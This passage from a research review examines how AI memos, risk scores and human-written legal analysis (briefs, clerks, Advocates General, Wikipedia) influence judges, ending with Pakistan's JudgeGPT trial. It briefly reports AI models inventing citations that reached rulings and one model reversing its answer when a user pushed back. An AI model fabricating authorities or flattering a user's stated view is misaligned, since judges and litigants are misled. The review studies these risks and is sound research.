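Two memos of equal quality can differ in length, confidence of wording and use of citations, but a PSA score can't be made more persuasive in any of these ways. A label such as "moderate" may have some effect, but it is the same for everyone with that score. The judges in the field studies saw advice that barely varied in tone or length, so the modest influence of risk scores doesn't show how much these would influence judges.

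A judge who sees only a score also has no reasoning to check for contradictions, whereas most readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues noticed a contradiction in the reasoning they read.

### What judges have that these readers lacked

Most participants in these experiments heard one side of a question, had little else to consult and did not have to defend their decision to anyone. Judges usually receive briefs from both sides, can look up the authorities and often have to give reasons for a ruling. Researchers have tested the first two safeguards, but not with judges in these experiments.

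The evidence is strongest for showing people opposing arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One group then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns each of up to 100 words. This group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group read a single AI arguing for one statement, and its accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate group started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve.

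An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), avoids that problem because people with mainstream scientific views began with almost the same accuracy in both groups. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after one-sided advice. Reading arguments on both sides may also make people more cautious in general. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read such arguments were less confident than people who read retrieved sources, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

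These debates were more balanced than most litigation, since equally capable models argued under the same word limit. Real parties may have lawyers of very different ability, or no lawyer. A judge may also receive a one-sided AI memo along with the briefs, and may read it first. None of these experiments tested whether opposing briefs protect a reader who has already seen such a memo.

Some evidence also supports giving people access to sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who were given links agreed with fewer wrong answers than those who were not. Warren and colleagues gave all their participants access to the evidence, so they could not measure the effect of access, but they did find that people will check sources when it is easy. With the documents in the same window, 64% of participants opened both for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. That is far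 more checking than Ding and colleagues saw, although the task also encouraged it by asking whether a claim needed more research. Legal software that showed cited passages in the same window could help judges catch fabricated citations, which have already reached some rulings.

None of these studies tests the effect of a duty to give reasons. Jones and colleagues asked people to write down a reason for their updated answer, and many still abandoned correct answers. But every participant had to give a reason, so we can't tell whether more would have done so without that requirement. A judge who has to explain a ruling may notice a missing step in the reasoning. But if the AI has already drafted the explanation, the judge can meet the duty by adopting its text.

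## Experiments on legal decisions with judges, law students and laypeople

Researchers have also tested AI advice on legal tasks, but they have rarely recruited judges, and the advice has rarely been a legal argument. When the advice was a prediction or a verdict, researchers usually knew which advice was wrong and could measure how people reacted to it. When it was legal text, they either used only sound text or did not check whether it was sound. There is therefore more evidence on how people treat a prediction or verdict about a defendant than on whether a judge would catch a mistake in a memo.

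### Judges who saw an explanation of the score

A counterfactual explanation describes how an AI's output would change if one of its inputs were different. For example, a judge might learn that the PSA would have led to a stricter recommendation if the defendant had missed one more court date. Formally, if a tool turns recorded facts x into an output f(x), the explanation gives the facts x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is a different output y′.

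Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested these explanations on eight sitting judges from two US states. The judges had an average of 16.4 years on the bench and already used the PSA. They thought aloud over a video call while deciding on release for fictitious defendants based on real cases from Iowa. For each defendant, the judges first saw the charge, the nine risk factors, the scores and a recommended level of release, and made a decision. They then saw which single changes to the record would have altered the recommendation, and could revise their decision.

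The researchers hoped that judges would notice when a recommendation depended heavily on one fact, so they could ask the lawyers about it or trust the recommendation less. Instead, the judges at first thought the changes were real. One thought a defendant with two missed court dates now had only one. Others were baffled that the same person's record seemed to have become both better and worse. When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges went back to their original decisions, and one of them asked the question in the paper's title.

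After the first four judges, the team added a live presentation with examples of how to use the explanations. Nearly all of the next four could explain the idea correctly before they started, but they reacted the same way as the first four.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Lawyers learn to ask questions about what someone did, such as whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted more carefully, but not what a formula would have produced for someone with a different past. The study did not test this idea. Several of the judges gave the score itself little weight, which may be a simpler explanation for why details of how it worked had little effect. One said they never looked at the PSA's recommendations in court. Another accepted the recommendation when the score was very low or very high, and studied the risk factors when it was in between.

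One judge did see a use for the explanations. If a single fact moved the recommendation several levels, this judge would question the tool's arithmetic. The judge might also ask about that fact at a hearing, for example whether a defendant who missed a court date long ago had since been through treatment.

These results are weak evidence that judges would ignore written reasoning, because a counterfactual explanation describes the tool, while a legal memo applies the law to the case, which is a judge's ordinary work. The interviews do support the idea that judges handle arguments better than numbers. One judge objected to a score of 2 for new criminal activity for a defendant with no record, apparently thinking the score described the current charge. The score predicts future crime, and the researchers think the defendant's youth raised it.

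Another judge said that trainers had asked judges to follow the PSA's recommendations so that researchers could evaluate them. Where judges are asked to do this, their agreement with the tool partly reflects the request.

### Laypeople who received a prediction

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 Americans to predict whether 50 real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. Participants read a few lines about each defendant's age, charge and criminal record, and made a first prediction. They then saw a computer program's prediction, were told that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer.

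Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions (7.6%), 340 of them towards the program's answer. Agreement with the program rose by 5.6 percentage points, from 71.7% to 77.3%. The PSA report in Dane County had an effect of the same size, although the two designs differ. Accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%, while participants would have scored about 68% by always copying the program.

Participants also seem to have been poor at choosing when to defer to the program. The published figures imply that the program was right in about 64% of disagreements. If participants had switched their answers just as often but at random, their accuracy would have improved by about as much as it did.

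Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that people were more likely to change their answer when the program predicted no reoffending. But participants initially disagreed with 33% of those predictions, compared with 19% of its predictions of reoffending, so there were more answers to change. After the advice, disagreement fell by 18% for predictions of no reoffending and by 26% for predictions of reoffending, so lenient advice was no more persuasive by this measure.

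In a second study, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. This did not make them follow the program more often, even when most of its early predictions were right, or less often when most were wrong. By contrast, feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues taught students to discount an adviser that kept defending wrong answers. People may expect a forecast to be wrong fairly often, especially if they know its error rate, but treat a false argument as a sign of a bad adviser. However, the Florida study had only 20 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

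In a third study, participants who gained 20 pence for each right answer and lost 20 pence for each wrong one were no more responsive to the program's advice than unpaid participants. Those who earned 10 pence each time they agreed with the program changed about 14% to 16% of their answers, roughly twice the usual rate. This fits Albright's argument that a recommendation can change decisions by changing the consequences for the person who follows it. Judges aren't paid to agree with an AI, but accepting a ready-made draft saves them work.

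### Before or after a first judgment

Participants in the Florida study always gave their own answer before they saw the program's, which may have limited the program's influence. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this order. Participants read witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave a rating of high or low without reasons. One group saw the AI's rating first, chose whether to confirm or modify it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other group gave their own judgment first.

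In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain judged three defendants, and the AI was wrong about the third. The table shows the share of correct answers for that defendant.

| | Own judgment | Answer after confirming or modifying the AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI's rating came first | 36.8% | 34.2% |
| Own judgment came first | 66.2% | 43.2% |

People who saw the AI's wrong rating before giving their own judgment were much less accurate than those who judged first. But the advantage of judging first mostly disappeared once those participants saw the rating. Their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2%.

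A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, had a similar result. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong and the evidence pointed to innocence, those who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, compared with 28 for those who saw it first. When the AI was wrong and the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Yet when participants confirmed or modified the AI's rating, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

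Anchoring theory predicts that the AI's analysis will affect judges less if they write down a provisional answer first. These experiments support only part of that prediction. Wrong advice harmed people's judgment more when they saw it before judging for themselves, but people whose first judgment was sound often changed it after seeing the advice. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by other teams in which judging first worked better, so the evidence is mixed. Agudo and colleagues suggest that another person should review any disagreement between the human and the AI. A court could do this only if it kept a record of the judge's first answer.

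Few people adopted the AI's mistake outright; in the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did. Of the 74 who made their own judgment first, 32 ended with the right answer, 10 accepted the wrong rating and the other 32 chose "medium". A judge can compromise like this on a prison term or an amount of bail, but not when the only choice is to grant or deny a motion.

The task imitated RisCanvi, a tool that officials in Catalonia use to assess how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that these officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. The officials would have reached some of the same ratings without the tool, but the procedure may also discourage disagreement, because a second person has to approve any change to the rating.

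### Law students with summaries and highlighted text

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 students from nine US law schools a task closer to a law clerk's work. In early 2022, they read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The students answered factual questions about each one, then rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. Some also saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI's summary, some saw both, and some had no AI help.

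Highlighting alone cut the average time from about 22 minutes to 16. The summary alone saved no time, and students with both were slower than those with only highlighting. Accuracy on the factual questions was between 85% and 88% in every group.

Neither kind of help significantly changed how students rated the plaintiff's case. This is mildly reassuring, because the summaries presented the plaintiff's allegations as facts, with one beginning "Defendant wrongfully attempted to collect a debt". But the students had the full complaint and would have known that it told only one side, and a single sentence is far less persuasive than several pages of argument.

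The experiment can't show whether students would have caught an AI error, because Nielsen and colleagues removed the weaker summaries before the experiment. Two attorneys rated the AI's summaries of 100 complaints, and the team chose only from the 58 that both considered ready to publish. The question about who should win also had no agreed right answer, so a change in the ratings would not have shown whether the students' judgment had improved or worsened.

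The team had first tried the task on crowdworkers, who did very badly even when their pay depended on accuracy. Many finished very quickly and scrolled through little of the document. Results from laypeople may therefore not predict how judges will respond to legal text. Laypeople predicted reoffending about as well as a risk tool in an earlier comparison that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite, but they may lack the skill or patience to read a complaint.

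Law students are closer to judges than laypeople are, but they may benefit more from AI. Nielsen and colleagues describe an experiment by Choi and Schwarcz in which a language model improved weaker students' exam performance more than stronger students'. Choi and Schwarcz suggested that the model might even make the best students perform worse. If so, experienced judges would benefit less from AI than experiments on students suggest.

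### Text that readers think a machine wrote

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text may also affect how they respond to it. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 288 laypeople in the UK. It used 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, each with one answer from ChatGPT-4o and one from a lawyer. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

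| | Model's advice | Lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown, first experiment | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People slightly preferred the model's advice when they did not know the source, but the difference was no longer significant when they knew it. In a third experiment, participants tried to tell which texts came from the model and did only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59).

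The model's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so length does not explain the preference. The model's text was harder to read by a standard formula, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while text from models often sounds confident.

The researchers did not assess whether the advice was correct, so a preference for the model could have been sensible or harmful. In one worrying published example, a user asked about a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law", and the model repeated this garbled name as though it were a real statute. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A judge would be much more likely than a layperson to notice the difference.

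Legal professionals reacted differently to text labeled as AI-generated. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) showed 33 lawyers and 42 law students in Czechia two short documents in which a debtor acknowledges a debt. People had written both documents, and both met the legal requirements. Each participant saw one document labeled "AI-generated" and the other labeled "human-crafted", with the labels swapped for about half of the participants.

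On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for correctness was 4.69 with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Thirty-five participants rated the document with the human label as more correct, 7 rated the one with the AI label as more correct, and 33 rated the two equally. The label seemed to affect lawyers less than students, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is evidence that an AI label can make legal professionals undervalue sound text. In the formula for aided accuracy, this scepticism would lower agreement with correct advice. It might also raise error recovery by encouraging closer reading, but Harasta and colleagues gave participants no legally defective document, so they could not test this. Participants also saw the two labels side by side, which invited a comparison that a judge with a single memo would not make.

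Together, the two studies suggest that judges may respond differently to a text if they know that a model wrote it. Judges know this when they ask an AI tool for a memo, but may not when a clerk gives them a draft, and would then respond to the draft without the caution that an AI label might prompt.

### The missing comparison

The legal website Lawfare reports that two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing hallucinations, which are material the model made up. It also describes a database of more than 1,800 legal decisions worldwide that discuss alleged or established AI hallucinations. These cases don't show how often judges catch such errors, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

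A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gave sitting judges a model's written reasoning that contained errors the researchers knew about. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes the closest study, a trial in Pakistan that randomly assigned 1,559 judges to different combinations of AI access and training but did not vary whether the AI's advice was sound. *Judge AI* compared a model's decisions with those of judges who never saw its reasoning.

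The experiments do not compare judges who see only a model's proposed answer with judges who see the same answer and the model's reasoning. Such a study would need both right and wrong answers, so that researchers could measure how often judges follow correct advice and how often they reach the right answer despite wrong advice. A third group would decide without AI, to show how often judges reach the model's answer on their own. A fourth group would see the answer with only a probability attached, to test directly whether findings about risk scores carry over to written reasoning.

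The errors in the memos should also vary. Readers in other experiments noticed contradictions more often than missing steps, so a study that used only invented citations could make judges look better at catching errors than they are. It would also need memos that misstate a fact in the record, leave out an important authority or apply the right rule badly. Some of the errors should be ones a model made on its own, rather than ones researchers told it to defend.

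Such a trial would need many more judges than the eight whom Yacoby and colleagues interviewed. Suppose that judges correct 30% of wrong answers when they see the answer alone and 45% when they also see the reasoning. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 160 decisions on wrong answers in each group. If each judge decided two such cases, each group would need at least 80 judges, and probably more, because two decisions by the same judge tend to be similar. Researchers can recruit far more judges than this when a court system takes part, as the Pakistan trial shows. Researchers could not knowingly give judges false advice in live cases, so they would have to use closed or invented cases whose legal questions have settled answers.

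## Evidence from legal analysis written by people

Judges relied on other people's legal writing long before they had risk scores. Lawyers send them briefs, law clerks write them memos and draft opinions, and some courts have official advisers who propose a ruling. This writing is much closer in form to a language model's analysis than a score from 1 to 6 is. Studies of it also give better evidence than risk scores do on whether written analysis influences judges, partly because one of the studies is a randomised experiment. But none of them measured how often judges catch mistakes in what they read.

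### Advisers who recommend a ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union has members called Advocates General, who do not decide cases. In some cases, an Advocate General presents a reasoned opinion in open court proposing how the judges should rule. The judges then deliberate in secret, without the Advocate General, and may reject the opinion. A draft ruling from a language model has a similar role.

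Arrebola, Mauricio and Jiménez Portilla (2016), in *An Econometric Analysis of the Influence of the Advocate General*, studied 285 cases from 1994 to 2014 in which someone asked the Court to annul an EU legal act. The Court was about 67 percentage points more likely to annul all or part of the act when the Advocate General had recommended doing so than when the Advocate General had recommended dismissing the case or declaring it inadmissible. Arrebola and colleagues write that annulment was "67 per cent more likely", but the figure is the difference between two probabilities. It hardly changed when they allowed for who had brought the case, which Advocate General wrote the opinion, how many judges sat, the subject and the type of act.

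No field study of risk scores found an effect nearly as large. But much of this gap may exist because the Advocate General and the judges consider the same facts and apply the same law, rather than because the opinion influences the judges. If the law clearly requires annulment, both will probably say so, even if the judges never read the opinion.

An invented example shows how large a gap this can produce. Suppose that 350 of 1,000 challenged acts are unlawful, and that the Advocate General and the Court each reach the right answer 90% of the time without consulting each other. The Advocate General recommends annulment in 380 cases, and the Court annuls in 290 of them (76%). In the other 620 cases, the Court annuls in 90 (15%). The gap is about 62 percentage points, even though the Advocate General had no influence on the Court.

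Arrebola and colleagues acknowledge that the clarity of the law may bias their estimate. They used the number of judges and the subject of the case as rough measures of that clarity, because larger panels tend to hear more difficult cases. But two fisheries cases before panels of the same size can differ greatly in strength. The stability of the 67-point gap shows only that the factors they measured do not explain it. They accept that their figure is "not a perfect representation of causality".

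The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2016) suggested a comparison with annulment cases that the Court decided without an opinion. This might help, but those cases are probably easier, because the Court goes without an opinion only when a case raises no new point of law. Sanchez-Graells also objected that the study treated inadmissible and dismissed cases as one outcome, although admissibility is often a simpler question. After the three researchers replied in *Creating reliable econometric models of the CJEU case law*, Sanchez-Graells wrote that settling the disagreement would probably take further studies.

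The Dane County trial showed how often the judge agreed with the recommendation without seeing it, but there is no such figure for the Advocates General's opinions. Arrebola and colleagues considered a proper experiment, in which an Advocate General might write two opposing opinions on one case for two panels of judges, each believing that it alone was deciding the case. They concluded that this was unfeasible.

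### Rulings that share wording with briefs

Researchers can also look for influence by comparing the wording of a ruling with what the judge read. In 2008, Pamela Corley used plagiarism-detection software to compare US Supreme Court majority opinions with the parties' briefs. Her abstract, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Much Do Supreme Court Opinions Borrow from the Briefs?*, reports a connection between the language of the two. The share of an opinion that matched a party's brief depended on the quality of the brief, how well its argument fitted the Court's ideology and how politically prominent the case was.

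Later work found similar overlaps. Adam Feldman searched almost 10,000 briefs from 1946 to 2014 for passages of at least six words that closely matched the Court's opinions, The New York Times reported. He thought the justices seemed to be using briefs "as a template" for their opinions. Empirical SCOTUS (2016), a website on Supreme Court data, listed the ten largest overlaps of the term that had just ended. Six involved federal government briefs, one of which shared 22% of its language with the Court's opinion in a case about the Menominee Tribe. Collins, Corley and Hamner, in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, found that justices also took language from outside groups' briefs, depending mainly on the quality of a brief's argument, its repetition and its ideological position.

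Overlap in wording is stronger evidence that the judge used the text than agreement on the outcome is, but it is still weak evidence that the text changed the ruling. A brief and an opinion may match because both quote the same statute, precedent or testimony. A justice may also decide for the government first, then take wording from its brief to save work. The link with ideology fits this explanation, since justices would borrow most from briefs they already agreed with.

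To measure how much a text influenced a ruling's wording, researchers need to know how similar the two would have been if the judge had never had access to the text. An experiment in Ireland provided that comparison.

### The Wikipedia experiment

Lower courts in Ireland must follow Supreme Court decisions, but in early 2019 Wikipedia had articles on only nine of them. In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) used this gap to run a randomised experiment. Law teachers and students at Maynooth University wrote articles on 154 more decisions. The team had matched the decisions in pairs from the same year and area of law, with similar numbers of past citations. They published one randomly chosen article from each pair on Wikipedia and held the other back. They then tracked how often judges cited each decision until the end of 2020.

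The effect of publishing the articles is the difference between two changes:

effect = (change in citations for decisions with published articles) − (change in citations for decisions with unpublished articles)

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the fall in court business during the pandemic, cancels out.

Across all three higher courts, publication raised citations by 0.12 per decision per month, or 23%. The evidence for this overall effect is not strong. If the articles had made no difference, a result this large would still occur about 7% of the time, or 12% by a simpler calculation that ignores the pairs. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022), the team's first report on the experiment, gave an increase of 39%, which the 2024 analysis replaces.

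The evidence is much stronger for the High Court, where most of the cases in these three courts begin. Its judges cited the decisions 66% more often, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand times. Each decision gained 0.13 citations a month from a base of 0.19, or roughly one extra citation every eight months. The result held when the team left out any one of the 77 pairs. Citations in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court did not measurably change.

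Thompson and colleagues had expected the largest effect in the High Court because of its workload. It had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, while the two appeal courts had one for every 26. The articles were also convenient, appearing as the first search result in almost every case. This fits the theory that people who are short of time rely more on whatever is easy to use. But the courts differ in other ways too, such as that appeal judges usually sit in panels, where a colleague may question a weak citation.

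### Did judges follow the articles' wording?

A judgment that cites a decision will share some words with any article about that decision. The unpublished articles showed how much similarity to expect when no judge could have read the article. To measure it, the team turned each text into a list of word counts, giving more weight to distinctive words than to common ones such as "the". For an article A and a judgment B, the similarity is:

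similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

Publication raised similarity by between 0.009 and 0.015, depending on the calculation. The increase remained when the team removed quotations from the articles, so it did not come only from the article and the judgment quoting the same passages of the original decision. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the articles themselves influenced the judges' language. However, the significance levels ranged from 3.5% to 13.7%, so some versions of the result could easily be due to chance. The method also ignores word order, so it can detect shared vocabulary but can't show that a judge adopted an article's argument.

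It is also unclear who read the articles. Judges or their assistants may have looked up the decisions, or lawyers may have used Wikipedia to write submissions that the judges then followed. The team could not get the submissions, so they looked at whether judges cited the decisions supportively or negatively. If only lawyers were using Wikipedia, both sides would cite more of the decisions that had articles, and judges would accept some and reject others. If judges were using it to support their own conclusions, mainly supportive citations should rise. Supportive citations rose, and negative ones hardly changed.

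This evidence is weaker than it looks because negative citations were rare. Before the experiment, the average decision had 3.0 supportive citations and 0.42 negative ones. A 20% rise in both would add 0.6 supportive citations and only 0.08 negative ones. Thompson and colleagues compared the absolute increases, so we should expect a gap even if Wikipedia had the same proportional effect on both. They acknowledge that lawyers may account for some of the effect.

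The experiment also did not test whether the articles changed who won. A judge who has already reached a conclusion may search for a precedent to support it, and the team assumes in its explanation that judges used Wikipedia in roughly this way. The experiment did not test whether judges would repeat an error, either. The articles were probably sound, because the writers had access to a university library and law teachers supervised the students. The experiment provides good evidence that easily available legal text affects which precedents trial judges cite, but it can't show how often judges rely on such text too much.

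### Law clerks and Supreme Court votes

Research on US Supreme Court clerks comes closer to measuring influence on outcomes. Clerks are usually recent law graduates who work for one justice for a year. They write memos on pending cases, discuss them with the justice and often draft opinions. Conservative justices may prefer conservative clerks, so a match between a clerk's politics and a justice's votes does not show that the clerk influenced the justice.

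Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, dealt with this by studying how each justice's votes from 1960 to 2009 changed from one term to the next as the clerks changed. Justices usually hire clerks well in advance, so a sudden shift in a justice's views is unlikely to explain the politics of clerks already hired. The team found political donations for 72% of the 1,599 clerks in the period and used them to estimate the clerks' politics.

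On average, a justice cast about 4% more conservative votes with their most conservative group of clerks than with their most liberal group, or about two extra conservative votes in every hundred. The difference was 17% in cases that reached the front page of the New York Times, 22% in legally significant cases and 12% in cases that divided the justices more evenly.

Bonica and colleagues used this pattern to examine whether justices leave decisions to their clerks or clerks persuade them. Clerks had little or no measurable influence in minor cases, where justices are less engaged and clerks should have the most influence if justices were leaving decisions to them. The team therefore thinks that clerks mostly persuade justices, and that they try hardest when a case is important. This evidence is only suggestive, since nobody observed the conversations between them.

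In Ireland, the effect appeared in the busiest court, but among the clerks it appeared in the most important cases. Both findings can be true, because a busy judge may take a precedent from a convenient source, while a justice with time to think may change a vote after hearing a good argument. If language models can influence judges in both ways, their influence would not be limited to routine cases or to judges who read carelessly.

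The study can't separate the effect of a clerk's written memo from that of daily conversation. Most clerks made their donations after the clerkship, so their politics may have changed in between. Because the study compared clerks with different politics rather than justices with and without clerks, it would also miss any influence that all clerks exerted in the same direction.

### How a language model differs from these advisers

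A language model's memo is similar in content to a clerk's memo, and a judge can get one as easily as a Wikipedia article. But it differs from both in the features that might affect how much a judge should trust it.

| Source of the analysis | Who answers for mistakes | What the author knows about the judge's views | Whether the parties see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate General | A named member of the court | Past rulings | Yes, but they have no right to reply |
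| Law clerk | The clerk, to the judge | A great deal, from daily contact | No |
| Party's lawyer | The lawyer who signs the brief | Past rulings | Yes, and the other side can answer |
| Wikipedia author | Usually nobody the judge can identify | Usually nothing | They can, but may not know the judge read it |
| Language model | The judge who uses it | Whatever the prompt and documents reveal | Usually not, unless the judge shares it |

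A clerk who invents a precedent may lose the judge's trust, and a lawyer who does so may face a penalty. A language model faces no such consequences, so judges have less reason to assume that its analysis is careful. But they may use it anyway. In Ireland, High Court citations rose even though readers could not tell who had written the articles.

A clerk who knows the judge's views may write what the judge wants to hear. A language model can do the same if the question reveals the judge's preference. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, one model often reversed its answer when a user argued against it. Judges can guard against this by seeking disagreement. Bonica and colleagues mention that Justice Antonin Scalia often deliberately hired liberal "counter-clerks". A judge could similarly ask a model for the best case against a provisional view, though none of these studies tested whether that helps.

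The volume of analysis is a bigger difference. In the 2000s, the US Supreme Court had an average of 38 clerks for 92 cases a term. A language model could write a long memo for every Irish High Court judge in every case, but the judges would have no more time to check the memos. Clerks also have varied politics, and each group works for one justice at a time. If many judges use the same model, any slant or recurring mistake could affect all their courts in the same direction.

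Language models also make different errors from people. A clerk may overemphasise the facts that favour one side, and a lawyer will do so on purpose. Judges know which side a brief is for and can discount it. When a language model invents or omits authorities, the judge can't predict which party the mistake will favour. Experience with one-sided briefs therefore only partly prepares judges to read a model's memo. Human and AI analysis also overlap, since some clerks and interns have used AI tools.

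Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to find mistakes in a brief, but nobody outside the judge's office can check a private memo, whether a clerk or a language model wrote it. Thompson and colleagues warned in 2022 that a litigant could edit a Wikipedia article about a precedent to favour their own case. The judge might then mistake that litigant's argument for independent confirmation of their brief. A model's memo could mislead the judge in the same way if its analysis favoured one party because that party's brief was better written.

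The evidence from human writing gives good reason to expect that language models will affect which authorities judges cite, especially in busy trial courts, but weaker reason to expect that they will change outcomes. Researchers cannot take an effect size from these studies and apply it to language models, because the studies measured different things and none compared sound analysis with analysis containing known errors. This evidence is no more informative about error recovery than the risk-score studies are.

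The Irish result applies most directly to a narrower use of language models, summarising earlier decisions. Thompson and colleagues noted in 2024 that commercial legal databases such as vLex were already using models for this. A judge who relies on such a summary is in much the same position as one who relies on a Wikipedia article about the case. However, law teachers supervised the people who wrote the Irish articles.

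## Field evidence on judges who use language models

Trial judges in Pakistan have had access to a language model for their daily work since March 2024, as part of the first large field experiment on generative AI in a national court system. Mehmood and colleagues built the tool, JudgeGPT, and randomly assigned 1,559 judges to different combinations of access and training. They found that districts with more early-trained judges resolved more cases, with no rise in appeals. The trial is good evidence that judges will use such a tool if someone teaches them how. The evidence that JudgeGPT made courts faster is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The trial also did not test whether judges followed the tool's wrong answers.

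### How JudgeGPT works

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had a backlog of 2.26 million cases in 2024. Its trial judges get little help with research or drafting. Before the experiment, only about a quarter of the participants were familiar with language models.

JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the software searches 128,292 Pakistani judicial opinions and 943 statutes, divided into passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It ranks the passages by how well their keywords match the question and adds the top ten to the judge's prompt. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources. The model also receives hidden instructions to cite only the cases it is given.

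The footnotes should make invented cases easy to catch, but they can't reveal a case that the search missed. A precedent that uses different words from the question may rank below the top ten results and never reach the model. Ho and Martin's agent had the same weakness.

Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, quotes Ash as saying that the way to fix hallucinations is to let models search for and verify sources. It adds that the team has not reported how often JudgeGPT hallucinates. It also quotes a judge who asks JudgeGPT to summarise ten-page precedents and "give me the crux". Such summaries can also leave out material without the judge noticing.

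### Who got the tool, and when

The judges fell into five groups:

| Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Course dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | Yes | Targeted | March–April 2024 |
| 492 | Yes | Targeted | September–October 2024 |
| 218 | Yes | Targeted | February–April 2025 |
| 180 | Yes | Generic | February–April 2025 |
| 182 (control) | No | Generic | February–April 2025 |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over Zoom, with assignments in which judges practised using AI for research, summaries and drafting. It also taught them to check the AI's answers against the sources. The generic course covered technology and law more broadly, including the limits and biases of AI, but did not teach judges to use JudgeGPT.

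Only 218 of the 1,197 judges with targeted training could have been assigned to the control group of 182. According to the design that Mehmood and colleagues registered in October 2024, the other 979 signed up in February of that year and were all due to get JudgeGPT and the targeted course. Chance decided only whether they got them in spring or autumn. The control group came from another 580 judges who signed up later. These later volunteers also differed from the earlier ones before any training. For example, they rated their confidence in legal research at about 6.2 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the earlier group.

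In a survey about three months after the training, 55% of control judges said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The figure was 13 percentage points higher among judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training when the team counted all 1,197. Among only the judges from the 218, the gap was about 8 points and not statistically significant.

The control group's 55% rate of AI use also means that the trial measured what a purpose-built tool and a course added in a court system where many judges already used AI, rather than the effect of using AI compared with not using it. Control judges could not log in to JudgeGPT, but they could use ChatGPT or any other commercial tool.

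Targeted training clearly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT. After 40 weeks with access, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for judges with generic training. The targeted course included assignments that required AI, which probably explains some of the gap, but the gap kept widening long after the course ended.

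Use of JudgeGPT eventually fell. In March 2025, 692 people logged in at least once, but in May 2026 only 234 of the roughly 1,500 people with accounts did. The influence of Virginia's risk tool also shrank over time. In Pakistan, though, some judges may have switched to newer commercial models, so the fall in logins doesn't necessarily mean they relied less on AI.

Judges receive the PSA risk report whether or not they want it, but they choose when to consult JudgeGPT. They may consult it on the cases they find hardest or on those they find most tedious, and these two uses would carry very different risks.

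### What judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to classify the judges' prompts. For the average judge, about 40% of use involved general questions about the law, such as the difference between two offences. Another 17% involved improving text the judge had written, 15% producing new text and 12% finding cases or statutes. About 8% involved asking how to rule in a particular case.

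The team also classified the prompts by how much of the thinking judges handed over. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges wanted information. In about a fifth, they had already made the decision and wanted help putting it into words. Another fifth were what the team calls "substantive AI delegation", in which judges asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Another described a dispute between two brothers over a business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

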